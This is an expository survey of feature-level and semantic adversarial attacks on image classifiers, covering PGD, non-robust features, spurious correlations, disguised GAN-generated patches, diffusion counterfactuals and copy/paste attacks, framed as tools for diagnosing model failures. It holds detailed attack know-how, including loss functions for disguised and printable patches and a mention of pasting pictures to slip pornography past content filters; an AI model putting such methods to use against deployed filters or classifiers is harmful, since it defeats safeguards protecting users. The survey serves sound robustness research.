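# Feature-level and semantic adversarial attacks as tools for diagnosing model failures

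## Adversarial examples and what they can say about a model

An adversarial example is an input that someone builds or chooses to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Attackers can use such inputs against deployed systems, but engineers can also use them to learn about a model's faults if they can describe what in the input caused the wrong answer. Researchers use feature-level and semantic attacks for this second purpose, looking for failures caused by things people can name, such as objects, textures, backgrounds, weather or wording. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and used image classifiers such as ResNet-50, a neural network from 2016, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

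The standard illustration is a cow on a beach. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". The usual explanation is that people mostly photograph cows on grass, so a classifier can do well in training by treating a green landscape as a cow. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) presents this explanation as a thought experiment, with cows in pastures and camels in deserts. Neither the thought experiment nor a few photographs tagged by another company's service can establish the cause.

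Beery and colleagues did measure the wider effect, using images from wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on images from ten camera locations. It mislabelled 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine other locations, though the region and species were the same. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate at the new locations was still more than twice as high, so the scenery around the animal did not fully explain why the classifier did worse there.

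### Attacks on pixels

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns a number for each class, its confidence in that class. Its answer is the class with the highest confidence. The network computes many layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, between the pixels and the confidences, which make up its latent representation of the picture. In ResNet-50, the last such layer holds 2,048 numbers, and each class score is a weighted sum of them.

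An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights, and can calculate how a small change in any pixel affects any output. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. An engineer testing their own company's model normally has white-box access, while a customer of a tagging service has black-box access.

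The standard attack looks for the most damaging small change to a picture $x$ whose true class is $y$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $\delta$ is the perturbation, a change to every pixel. $L$ is the loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true class little confidence. The bound $\varepsilon$ usually limits how far any one pixel may move, often to about 8 steps out of 255. Unlike training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss, the attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

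*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) solves this problem with projected gradient descent. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back into it, and repeats. Training on the resulting pictures produces a robust model, meaning one whose answers don't change under small perturbations. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, called the target class, instead lowers the loss for that answer. The picture's true class is then called the source class.

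Adversarial changes can be too small for a person to see. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph that a classifier labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. After a single gradient step that changes no pixel by more than 4 parts in 255, the classifier assigns the photograph to another class.

A little algebra explains why the perturbation looks like noise. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, start from the linear approximation of the confidence in class $c$ near a picture $x_0$:

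$$f_c(x)\approx f_c(x_0)+w\cdot(x-x_0),\qquad w=\nabla_x f_c(x_0)$$

The gradient $w$ is the simplest feature attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. Its negative is the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the confidence fastest. If the attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its gradient, the confidence falls by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so the sum can be large even when every term is tiny. The calculation does not favour neighbouring pixels that together form an edge or an object.

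An engineer therefore learns little from the result beyond the fact that the attack worked. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two adversarial patches, small images that change a model's answer when inserted into other pictures. Both were designed to make a ResNet-50 label bees as flies. Optimising one patch pixel by pixel produced a fine-grained pattern with no recognisable object. Optimising the other through an image generator produced coloured circles, which suggest a hypothesis that an engineer can test.

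### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether pixel noise that is meaningless to people is also unrelated to what a model has learned. For each training picture, they picked a wrong class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier choose that class, and relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the new training set simply looked mislabelled, with a slightly altered cat labelled "deer", for example. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on the original test set, which had unaltered pictures and correct labels.

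| Training set | CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small pictures) | Restricted ImageNet (fewer, broader classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the more surprising one because every cat in that training set, for example, was labeled a deer. A classifier that learned what cats look like would have called the cats in the test set deer and scored close to zero. The actual classifier scored 43.7% because the perturbations carried patterns that go with the classes in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns useful, non-robust features. They correlate with the correct label, but a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards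 any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it.

The result has held up, with a qualification. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then tested whether every adversarial example works this way. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting weights and measured how far the perturbation moved the copies' average output. A score of 1 meant the copies responded as if to an ordinary picture of the other class, and a score near 0 meant they hardly responded. With a perturbation bound of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255.

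Crawford and colleagues call the low-scoring examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots in one set of weights. They also built examples designed not to carry over to the copies. Ordinary flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes restored the correct label for about 86% of these, and classifiers trained on them after relabelling scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. So a failure that disappears when the engineer retrains the same network is probably weak evidence about the training data.

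Ilyas and colleagues argue that while a model relies on patterns people cannot see, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually drives the model's behaviour. This limits every method in this field, because an attack built from features people can name can expose only the behaviour that depends on such features. Robust models rely less on the invisible patterns, which makes their internal features easier to read.

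### Attacks on things people can name

A feature-level attack optimises a visible feature, usually by changing the latent representation inside an image generator, so that the search covers recognisable images rather than pixel noise. Casper and colleagues require that a person can describe the resulting feature and that it works across many images, so that the description generalises. A semantic attack searches changes that people can list in advance, such as background, pose, weather or wording, for those that make the model fail. Neither kind has to keep the change invisible, so a person has to confirm that the true class has not changed, which the small bound $\varepsilon$ would otherwise guarantee.

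These searches often turn up a spurious feature. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) defines core features as those that are always part of the object, and spurious features as those that tend to occur with it but are not part of it, such as fingers for the class "band aid". In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), crowd workers judged five highly predictive features for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and called at least one spurious in 357 classes. *Symbal* (2026), a method for finding errors in machine-written image captions, starts from the observation that spurious correlations still produce systematic errors in newer models.

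Overall accuracy can hide the damage because the spurious feature is usually present in the test pictures too. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The usual test case is Waterbirds, a dataset that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced. Its four groups are land birds and water birds, each shown on land and on water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) explains that the dataset's makers deliberately kept the unusual pairings rare. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ordinary training reached 98.08% accuracy with the groups weighted by their training proportions, but 70.65% on the worst group. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the figures were 95.33% and 44.89%.

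Worst-group accuracy is a reliable measure only if the groups are well chosen. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of images within the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of one leading method fell by about 34.7%.

Unlike a spurious feature, which gets into a model by accident, a trojan is a fault that someone plants on purpose so that a chosen trigger causes a chosen wrong answer. Attackers plant trojans to do harm, but researchers also plant them to test diagnostic tools, because they know in advance which fault a tool should find.

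### Systematic errors, and the work of fixing them

Every classifier makes mistakes, so a list of failures is not yet a diagnosis. The useful finding is a systematic error: a group of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model fails much more often than usual. A subset of a dataset that shares such a property is called a slice. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, compare two error rates, and their difference gives the size of the error. For a class $y$ and a description $z$,

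$$\Delta(z,y)=P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z,y\big)-P\big(f(x)\neq y\mid y\big)$$

The first term is the error rate on pictures of the class that fit the description, and the second is the error rate on pictures of the class in general. Wiles and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on generated photographs of flies. It failed on 0.48% of them overall and on 4.11% of those with the fly on a flower, so $\Delta$ is 3.63 percentage points, and the error rate is roughly nine times as high. The classifier still labelled about 96% of the flies on flowers correctly. Specific mistakes can increase by a much larger factor than the total error rate. The rate of calling the fly a bee rose from 0.0014% to 0.72%.

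Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, use a baseline that subtracts the error even a perfect classifier would make on the same subgroup. If the description is "a fly in near darkness", nobody could identify the insect, so their formula would not report a large systematic error, but the formula above would. The perfect classifier's error can't be computed directly, so they search only among descriptions under which the class stays unambiguous and treat the unavoidable error as zero.

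Turning such a finding into a better model takes several steps, which the cow can illustrate:

1. Find a candidate failure. A search reports that the classifier misses cows on beaches.
2. Test it with natural inputs, meaning real photographs of cows on beaches, in case the failure belongs to the generated pictures.
3. Check the cause. The sand may be to blame, but so may the missing grass, the glare, or the fact that beach cows tend to stand further from the camera.
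4. Measure usefulness: whether engineers who have the tool find the fault more often, or sooner, than engineers who do not.
5. Repair the model, for instance by adding cows on beaches to its training data.
6. Retest, on fresh pictures of cows on beaches and on everything the model used to get right.

The argument for using attacks as debugging tools is that they can find failures a dataset would miss. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that test sets and dataset-analysis tools can only expose failures on features the data contains, while an attack can construct the missing input. Developers of current vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, make the same argument. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) adds that hand-made benchmarks miss what their makers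 overlook. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) pairs "passive mining" of errors in labelled data with an "active discovery" loop, in which a stronger model probes a weaker one. The loop found kinds of failure that none of the developers' starting hypotheses covered. There are three reasons to doubt the value of attacks. First, the inputs may be machine-made pictures unlike anything the model will meet in use. Second, the explanation may be wrong. For example, a patch that looks to a person like coloured circles may work through some hidden motif in its pixels. Third, attacks may reveal nothing more than the model's ordinary errors do. Casper and colleagues raise this objection against dataset-analysis tools, because an engineer who already has the data may do as well or better by looking through it by hand, and it applies to attacks too unless they find failures that the data does not contain.

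## Making an adversarial feature with an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. If an attacker changes those numbers, or the activations inside the generator, whole shapes and textures change together. Searching this way can favor images that look like objects, which a search over pixels does not.

### Early searches

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the rule that an adversarial example must stay close to an existing picture. For them, any image counts as an unrestricted adversarial example if the classifier's answer differs from the one a person would give. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator draws pictures while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Their generator $g$ also takes a class label,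 so they could ask for a handwritten 7 or a female face. An auxiliary classifier $c$, trained alongside it, estimates which class a picture shows. The attack looks for random numbers $z$ that minimise

$$-\log f\big(y_{\text{target}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big)+\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}-\lambda_2\log c\big(y_{\text{source}}\mid g(z,y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

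The term with $f$, the attacked classifier, falls as $f$ becomes more confident in the target class. The sum over the $m$ entries of $z$ penalises any that drift more than $\epsilon$ from a random starting point $z^0$. Without this penalty, the search might return the same picture every time. The term with $c$, the auxiliary classifier, falls when $c$ still recognises the source class.

None of this guarantees that a person would recognise the source class too, so Song and colleagues showed each picture to five crowd workers and took the majority label. Their attacks on robust models succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST digits, 84.2% on SVHN digits and 91.1% on CelebA celebrity faces. Projected gradient descent, limited to small perturbations, succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time against the same kinds of model.

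The crowd workers were necessary. In another test on handwritten digits, Song and colleagues attacked two classifiers that have a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, and kept only the pictures that the classifier got wrong. The workers accepted 86.6% and 88.8% of these as the intended digit overall, but only 48.3% and 57.3% when that digit was 1. In the other cases, the generator had not drawn a recognisable 1.

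Guo and colleagues write that attacks on latent representations often transfer better between models than pixel attacks do. Song and colleagues found only moderate transfer. The pictures they made to attack one robust digit classifier fooled it every time, but five other classifiers each labeled between 77.1% and 95.1% of them correctly. Most of the pictures therefore exposed a weakness of one trained model, and they are weak evidence about what models in general learn from the digit dataset.

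*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a diagnosis by searching over named attributes. It used face-editing networks that take a photograph and a number for each attribute, such as eyeglasses, age or nose shape. The attack adjusts those numbers until a gender classifier's prediction changes. The classifier was 99.7% accurate on ordinary test photographs. On 500 faces, its accuracy fell to 52% when the attack could change only eyeglasses, 35% when it could change only age, and 14% when it could change only nose shape. Accuracy fell to between 1% and 3% when a single network edited three attributes at once, but only to 18% or 20%, depending on the attributes, when three single-attribute networks were chained together.

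The search mattered, because the worst of ten random settings of the same attributes usually left accuracy above 80%. The results also depended on the editing network. With a different editor and five attributes, the attack left accuracy at 70.4%, while random settings lowered it to 32.8%. Joshi and colleagues also warn that attributes are hard to separate. An editor that adds glasses may change the face in other ways, so the attribute's name is only a first guess at the cause of the error.

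Neither method was much use for diagnosing an ImageNet classifier. Each search produced one picture, and someone still had to work out what many such pictures had in common. An attribute editor names the feature, but only from a list its makers prepared in advance, and no short list would suit ImageNet, whose classes include both bees and frying pans. Casper and colleagues point out that earlier attacks of this kind targeted small classifiers trained on simple datasets, such as digits, clothing and faces.

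### One feature that works on many pictures

Casper and colleagues wanted a single feature that would push almost any photograph towards a chosen target class. They used BigGAN, a generator from 2018 that draws pictures of ImageNet classes, and kept its weights fixed. They optimised a perturbation $\delta$ to the activations in one of its inner layers, and found that slight changes to its inputs helped as well. They put the altered output to use in three ways:

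- **Patch.** The generator draws a small square picture, which the attacker inserts into a photograph. It covers 1/16 of the image.
- **Region.** The attacker starts from a generated picture and replaces the activations in one square block of the layer. The later layers draw the rest of the picture around the change, so it blends in. The block stays in the same place throughout the search.
- **Generalised patch.** The attacker makes a region attack, compares the picture before and after, smooths the difference and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. The result is an irregular cut-out that the attacker can place anywhere on another image.

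All three minimise the same loss:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a source image, $t$ a random transformation and $l$ a random location, which matters only for the two kinds of patch. The function $A$ builds the attacked image, and $C$ is the classifier. The cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{x-ent}}$ is small when $C$ is confident in the target class $y_{\text{targ}}$. For patches, the transformations were colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and shifts of perspective. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random choices of $x$, $t$ and $l$. Averaging favours features that work across many images and conditions, because a feature that works in only one photograph or one corner barely lowers the average loss. Such general features are more likely to reflect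 something the model has learned about the target class.

The other part of the loss, $L_{\text{reg}}$, controls what the feature looks like. In the basic attack, it contains a total variation penalty, which grows when neighbouring pixels differ sharply and so discourages fine-grained patterns. But the easiest way to make a classifier answer "fly" may be to draw a fly, and an engineer would learn nothing from that. Casper and colleagues therefore added three disguise terms:

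$$L_{\text{reg}}(a)=\lambda_1 TV(a)+\lambda_2L_{\text{logistic}}[D(P(a))]+\lambda_3H[C'(P(a))]-\lambda_4L_{\text{x-ent}}[C'(P(a)),\,y_{\text{targ}}]$$

$P(a)$ is the patch, cut out of the attacked image $a$ and resized. The term with $D$, the GAN's discriminator, is small when $D$ classifies the patch as a real picture. $H$ is the entropy of the output of a classifier $C'$, and it is small when $C'$ assigns most of the probability to a few classes, as it would for a picture of one definite thing. The last term is subtracted, so it favours patches that $C'$ does not classify as the target class. The formula doesn't specify what the patch should depict instead, so the optimisation determines this. Casper and colleagues used robust models for $C'$ because the resulting patches were easier to interpret. They wanted to show engineers which realistic features could cause a mistake, not to fool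 people.

### Results on ResNet-50

To test which parts of the method mattered, Casper and colleagues compared seven variants on a ResNet-50. One was the full method, three left out one disguise term each, and another left out all three. The sixth kept the disguise terms but optimised pixels without the generator. The last used neither the generator nor the disguise terms, making it an ordinary pixel-level adversarial patch.

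For each variant, they drew target classes at random and made patches until 250 had passed a disguise check, which required that the ResNet-50 not label the patch on its own as the target class. They then inserted each patch into 100 source images and averaged the network's confidence in the target class. The ordinary pixel patches were the least effective of the seven variants. Of the other six, some fooled the network more strongly and others passed the disguise check more often. An attacker can adjust the weights $\lambda$ to trade one of these strengths for the other.

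A successful patch does far more than add a small picture of the target class to the scene. Casper and colleagues checked this by shrinking natural photographs of the target class and using them as patches. The network's mean confidence in the target class was only 0.0024, and patches cropped from the centre of such photographs gave 0.0018.

One weakness of the disguise check is that it relies on the network under attack. Casper and colleagues also used another classifier, Inception-v3, in place of human judges, and measured realism by its confidence in the class that the patch appeared to show. The full method and the variant without the discriminator term scored highest. The discriminator term apparently added little by this measure, though a classifier's confidence is a rough substitute for asking people.

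The patches also worked when printed and photographed, though less well. Casper and colleagues made another 100 disguised patches, printed the ten with the highest mean target confidence and photographed each one next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network had labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch. Across the 90 photographs, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. Printing and photographing reduced the patches' effect by less than half, so their mean confidence in digital images must have been below about 0.62. Some printed patches therefore work, but the mean of 0.312 would overstate the performance of a typical one because these were the best ten of 100. The 90 photographs are also not independent, since each patch appears in nine of them and each object in ten.

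Casper and colleagues also optimised patches against a group of other networks and then tested them on a ResNet-50 that was not in the group. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction gave a mean target confidence above 0.1. An attacker without white-box access would therefore need to try many patches. Engineers testing their own model would have little reason to use this less reliable method, since they can optimise patches against the model directly.

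Some features were easy to interpret. Patches aimed at "barbershop" showed stripes like those of a barber's pole, which is a sensible association. Patches aimed at "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, an association that Casper and colleagues describe as a socially harmful bias. They add that simpler methods, which generate an input that strongly activates the output for one class, can also reveal such associations. The attack's particular advantage is that it takes the source images into account. The features that cause bees to be classified as flies differ from those that cause traffic lights to be classified as flies, and an image generated only to represent the class "fly" would miss this difference.

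Training on the attacks helped in a limited test. For five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, Casper and colleagues built sets of 1,024 images, half of them attacked, and trained the network to tell the two classes apart. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average, with gains of 60 points for patches and 32 for region attacks. Choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among 1,000, so this is weak evidence of how well the full classifier would resist attacks.

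### Choosing a set-up and spotting a bad result

An engineer must first decide whether to change a patch or the whole image. A patch is separate from its surroundings, so the engineer can see which part of the picture caused the failure, then look for a natural object that resembles the patch and paste that in instead. But a patch also looks stuck on, and a deployed model might never be given anything like it. Region attacks blend in better, but they need a generated source picture. Casper and colleagues tried a fourth type, which alters some of the layer's channels across the entire picture. It mostly changed textures, and they could not easily make one perturbation work on all images, so they used one that worked on a single source class.

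The choice of source images determines what kind of feature the search targets. Averaging over all of ImageNet targets a feature that pushes any image towards the target class. Averaging over bees alone targets a feature that makes the model mistake a bee for a fly, which is often closer to a fault that an engineer would care about. Covering every such pair would take many searches, because 1,000 classes give 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target, and the original method yields one patch per search.

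In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues avoided some of this work by fine-tuning the generator itself instead of perturbing its activations for every new patch. The fine-tuned generator produces a distribution of adversarial patches and can supply many of them quickly, which makes it more practical to discard most of them. Its patches also look different from those of the original method, so the two methods can suggest different hypotheses. For every feature-synthesis tool in the benchmark, including the fine-tuned generator, they made 100 images and kept the ten with the lowest loss. Both versions of the attack were among the best single tools for helping people find planted trojans.

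A common failure is a patch that simply depicts the target class, despite the disguise terms. In another case, the target was "pufferfish" but the patch clearly showed a crane, and the network classified it as a crane at full size. The crane had some of a pufferfish's colours and pattern, and when the patch was shrunk and inserted into a photograph, it may have kept that pattern but lost the fine detail that identified it as a crane. Casper and colleagues suggest that the attack may be exploiting a bias towards features of a certain size. They also note that people find it much easier to spot traces of the target class once they know what it is. An engineer could guard against this by asking a colleague to describe the patch before hearing the target.

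Fine-grained texture, which usually results from optimising pixels directly, is another warning sign. Some of the pixel patches in the comparison still faintly resembled ordinary things because the search had started from a generated picture, so the resemblance probably doesn't help explain what fools the network.

Screening may be the largest overlooked demand on a researcher's time. As Casper and colleagues add goals, such as working on every image, surviving transformations and staying disguised, the attacks succeed less often and take longer, leaving more failures for someone to sort through. The whole project took under 400 hours of computing, mostly on modest graphics cards, so a person's time may well be a tighter limit than computing time. Screening also affects the evidence, because a striking patch picked from a hundred shows that a weakness exists but not how common it is.

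### Editing one picture until the answer changes

The alternative is to edit a whole photograph slightly until the classifier's answer changes. Researchers call the result a visual counterfactual explanation. For example, it might show that the classifier would have called a horse a zebra if the horse had stripes. A good counterfactual really does turn into the other class, whereas an attack should change only the model's answer. An edit therefore reveals a fault only when it changes the answer without changing the object's true class.

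Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, made such edits for ImageNet classifiers with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. They add noise to a photograph until it is halfway to pure noise, then remove the noise, adjusting each step to raise the classifier's confidence in the new class and keep the picture close to the original. Starting halfway preserves much of the layout. In one example, mashed potato became guacamole in the same bowl.

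With an ordinary classifier, the nudges made almost no visible change, and the result resembled a pixel attack. Augustin and colleagues solved this with a robust model, whose gradients follow visible features. They rotate the robust model's gradient until it lies within 30 degrees of the ordinary classifier's gradient. Because this angle is less than 90 degrees, the step still raises the ordinary classifier's confidence, while adding visible structure from the robust model's gradient.

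This borrowing raises doubt about which model's features the picture shows. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested the approach on several classifiers, only one of them robust. With the robust classifier, around 70% of the edited images really turned into the target class. With the others, small changes fooled the classifier without truly changing what the picture showed. The paper argues that the counterfactual method is not to blame and that such results should lower a user's trust in the classifier. This finding about the model is useful to an engineer, but the edited picture no longer explains much.

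Augustin and colleagues asked 20 people to judge edits made for a robust ResNet-50, which is the easy case. The participants called the changes meaningful in 62.0% of images and found 34.7% of the images realistic. For two older methods, they called the changes meaningful in 48.4% and 38.7% of images.

Later methods do not need the robust helper. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) optimises the inputs to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, by passing gradients back through the entire generation process. These inputs are the starting noise and the internal codes that represent the text prompt, so nobody has to find the right wording. Besides counterfactuals, the method generates images on which two classifiers disagree, by maximising one classifier's confidence in a class minus the other's.

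One of the two models was CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name, and the other was a network trained on ImageNet. The search found waffles that CLIP labelled "waffle iron", stone bridges that it labelled "steel arch bridge" and a spoon on a wooden table that it labelled "wooden spoon". The three researchers then found similar real photographs in LAION-5B, a very large collection of web images, and CLIP made the same mistakes on them. They think CLIP probably makes these mistakes because it responds to parts of the class name. The real photographs make the finding much stronger than the generated pictures alone would.

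They also criticise patch attacks because a pasted patch does not fit its surroundings and the image usually looks unrealistic. That criticism is fair. A whole-image search produces more realistic images, but everything in the scene may change, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered. The method is also limited to images that Stable Diffusion can generate.

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) addresses the problem of too many changes by using feature attribution to choose which region to edit. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) describes the changes in words and applies this method to a classifier that decides whether an image is private, which people disagree about. Neither method needs a robust model or extra training of the classifier.

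*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) leaves out the classifier, arguing that any counterfactual guided by one inherits its shortcuts and errors. The method learns from the data which factors differ between two groups, such as healthy people and patients, and swaps only those factors. This makes sense for studying how the groups differ. A search meant to debug a classifier should expose its shortcuts, so for that purpose the method would be more useful as a reference, showing what a sound classifier should respond to.

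### Detect and the question of relevance

With most of these methods, a person has to decide whether an edit should have changed the model's answer. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool meant to automate that judgement. Detect uses StyleGAN, an image generator with thousands of internal channels, many of which each control one visible property, such as eyebrow shape or lighting.

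To test a classifier that detects eyeglasses, Detect generates a face and computes which of the generator's channels affect the classifier's score most. It then changes those channels one at a time, in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence. A channel counts as influential if the score moves by more than 40%. A vision-language model compares the face before and after the change, with the changed area highlighted, and judges whether the glasses themselves changed. By majority vote over these judgements, an influential channel is labelled relevant if it changes the glasses and spurious if it doesn't. For relevant channels, Detect searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's answer, which gives test images close to the classifier's decision boundary.

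Chen and colleagues applied this method to two classifiers with similar accuracy. One was a ResNet-50 that they had trained in full on CelebA. The other was SWAG ViT, a vision transformer they chose for its reputation for resisting spurious features. Its main layers stayed frozen while a small set of final layers learned the task.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on eyeglasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
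| Influential edits that changed the glasses | 329 | 55 |
| Influential edits that changed something else | 86 | 113 |
| Relevant channels | 68 | 39 |
| Spurious channels | 36 | 56 |
| Relevant share of influential channels | 0.65 | 0.41 |

SWAG ViT relied more than the ResNet-50 on features other than glasses. About two thirds of its influential edits were spurious, compared with about a fifth for the ResNet-50. Its leading spurious features were broad, such as face width, lighting and exposure, while the ResNet-50's were more local and included eyebrow height and clothing. The models' test accuracies differed by only half a percentage point, so they did not reveal this difference.

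Chen and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers kept SWAG ViT from adapting to the task. That is plausible, but they compared only one model of each kind, and the two differ in architecture, earlier training and the share of layers trained on the task, so the experiment cannot separate these causes. The channel counts are also rough. The relevant and spurious channels add up to 104 for the ResNet-50 and 95 for SWAG ViT, but there were only 94 and 60 distinct channels, respectively, so some must have been counted as both. The counts of edits don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

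StyleGAN's channels don't separate features perfectly, so one that changes the glasses may also alter nearby shading or eyebrows. Detect treats such a channel as relevant and ignores the side effects. Chen and colleagues also warn that a general vision-language model may lack the knowledge to judge relevance in fields such as medicine or species identification. For dog breeds, they used a simpler version that skips this judgment.

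They then tried to repair the ResNet-50 by retraining only its final layer on a mixture of 80% original CelebA photographs and 20% faces generated by Detect. Generated faces with spurious changes kept their original labels, while the vision-language model relabelled those with relevant changes. Accuracy on held-out generated faces rose from 0.935 to 1.000, and accuracy on the CelebA test set stayed at 0.997.

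The second figure is reassuring because it suggests that the repair did not damage ordinary performance. The first is weaker evidence than it looks because the held-back faces came from the same generator and got their labels in the same way as the faces used for the repair, so the model may have learned to handle StyleGAN's faces in particular. Chen and colleagues did not report the relevant share of influential channels after the repair, so it is unknown whether the ResNet-50 stopped responding to eyebrows and clothing.

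## Testing a suspected weakness with pasted natural objects

A synthetic patch can lead an engineer to suspect, for example, that coloured balls make a classifier mistake bees for flies. The patch cannot confirm this, because the optimisation that produced the balls also adjusted every other detail, any of which may be fooling the network. A copy/paste attack tests the suspicion by pasting one natural photograph into another and checking whether the classifier gives a wrong answer.

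Pasting in natural objects is a stricter test than using a synthetic patch because a person has to describe the model's mistake well enough to reproduce it with photographs that nobody optimised. If the synthetic patch works through a hidden pattern in its pixels, a photograph of real coloured objects almost certainly lacks that pattern and should have no effect. Natural objects can also appear together outside the laboratory. Casper and colleagues mention a case in which people pasted small pictures into pornographic images to get them past content filters.

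If a pasted object doesn't cause the expected error, the suspected weakness may still be real, since the tester may have chosen the wrong photograph, size or position. If it does cause the error, the result supports the description of the weakness but doesn't prove it. For example, a traffic light pasted onto a picture of a bee has coloured circles, but it also has a dark casing and a pole, and it covers part of the bee. Any of these could have caused the error.

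### Early cases found by hand

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped the features inside InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. They ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They arranged the activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and generated an image to represent the average activation in each cell. To estimate how much a cell supports a class, they multiplied its average activation $h$ by the gradient of the class logit, $h\cdot\nabla_h\,\text{logit}_c$, where the logit is the raw score before the network converts it to a confidence.

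Comparing the features that support two similar classes can suggest objects to paste. One feature that supported "great white shark" over "grey whale" seemed to respond both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top answer to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Another comparison suggested that the network recognises scuba divers partly through a feature for steam locomotives, which apparently also responds to metal air tanks.

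Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches per pair of classes on 1,000 training pictures. The patches changed the network's answer to the target class in about 40% of pictures, or about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each picture. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise, because covering part of an object can change the answer regardless of what covers it. They tested only one network and acknowledge that optimised adversarial patches work far more reliably.

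Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, introduced the name "copy-paste" for these examples. They studied a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. For each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where the neuron was most active, then searched for a logical combination of labelled concepts that covered the same regions, such as "water or river, but not blue". They scored each combination by dividing the area the two sets of regions shared by the total area they covered. Allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average score from 0.059 to 0.099, which still leaves most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained. Of the 128 neurons they inspected by hand, 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

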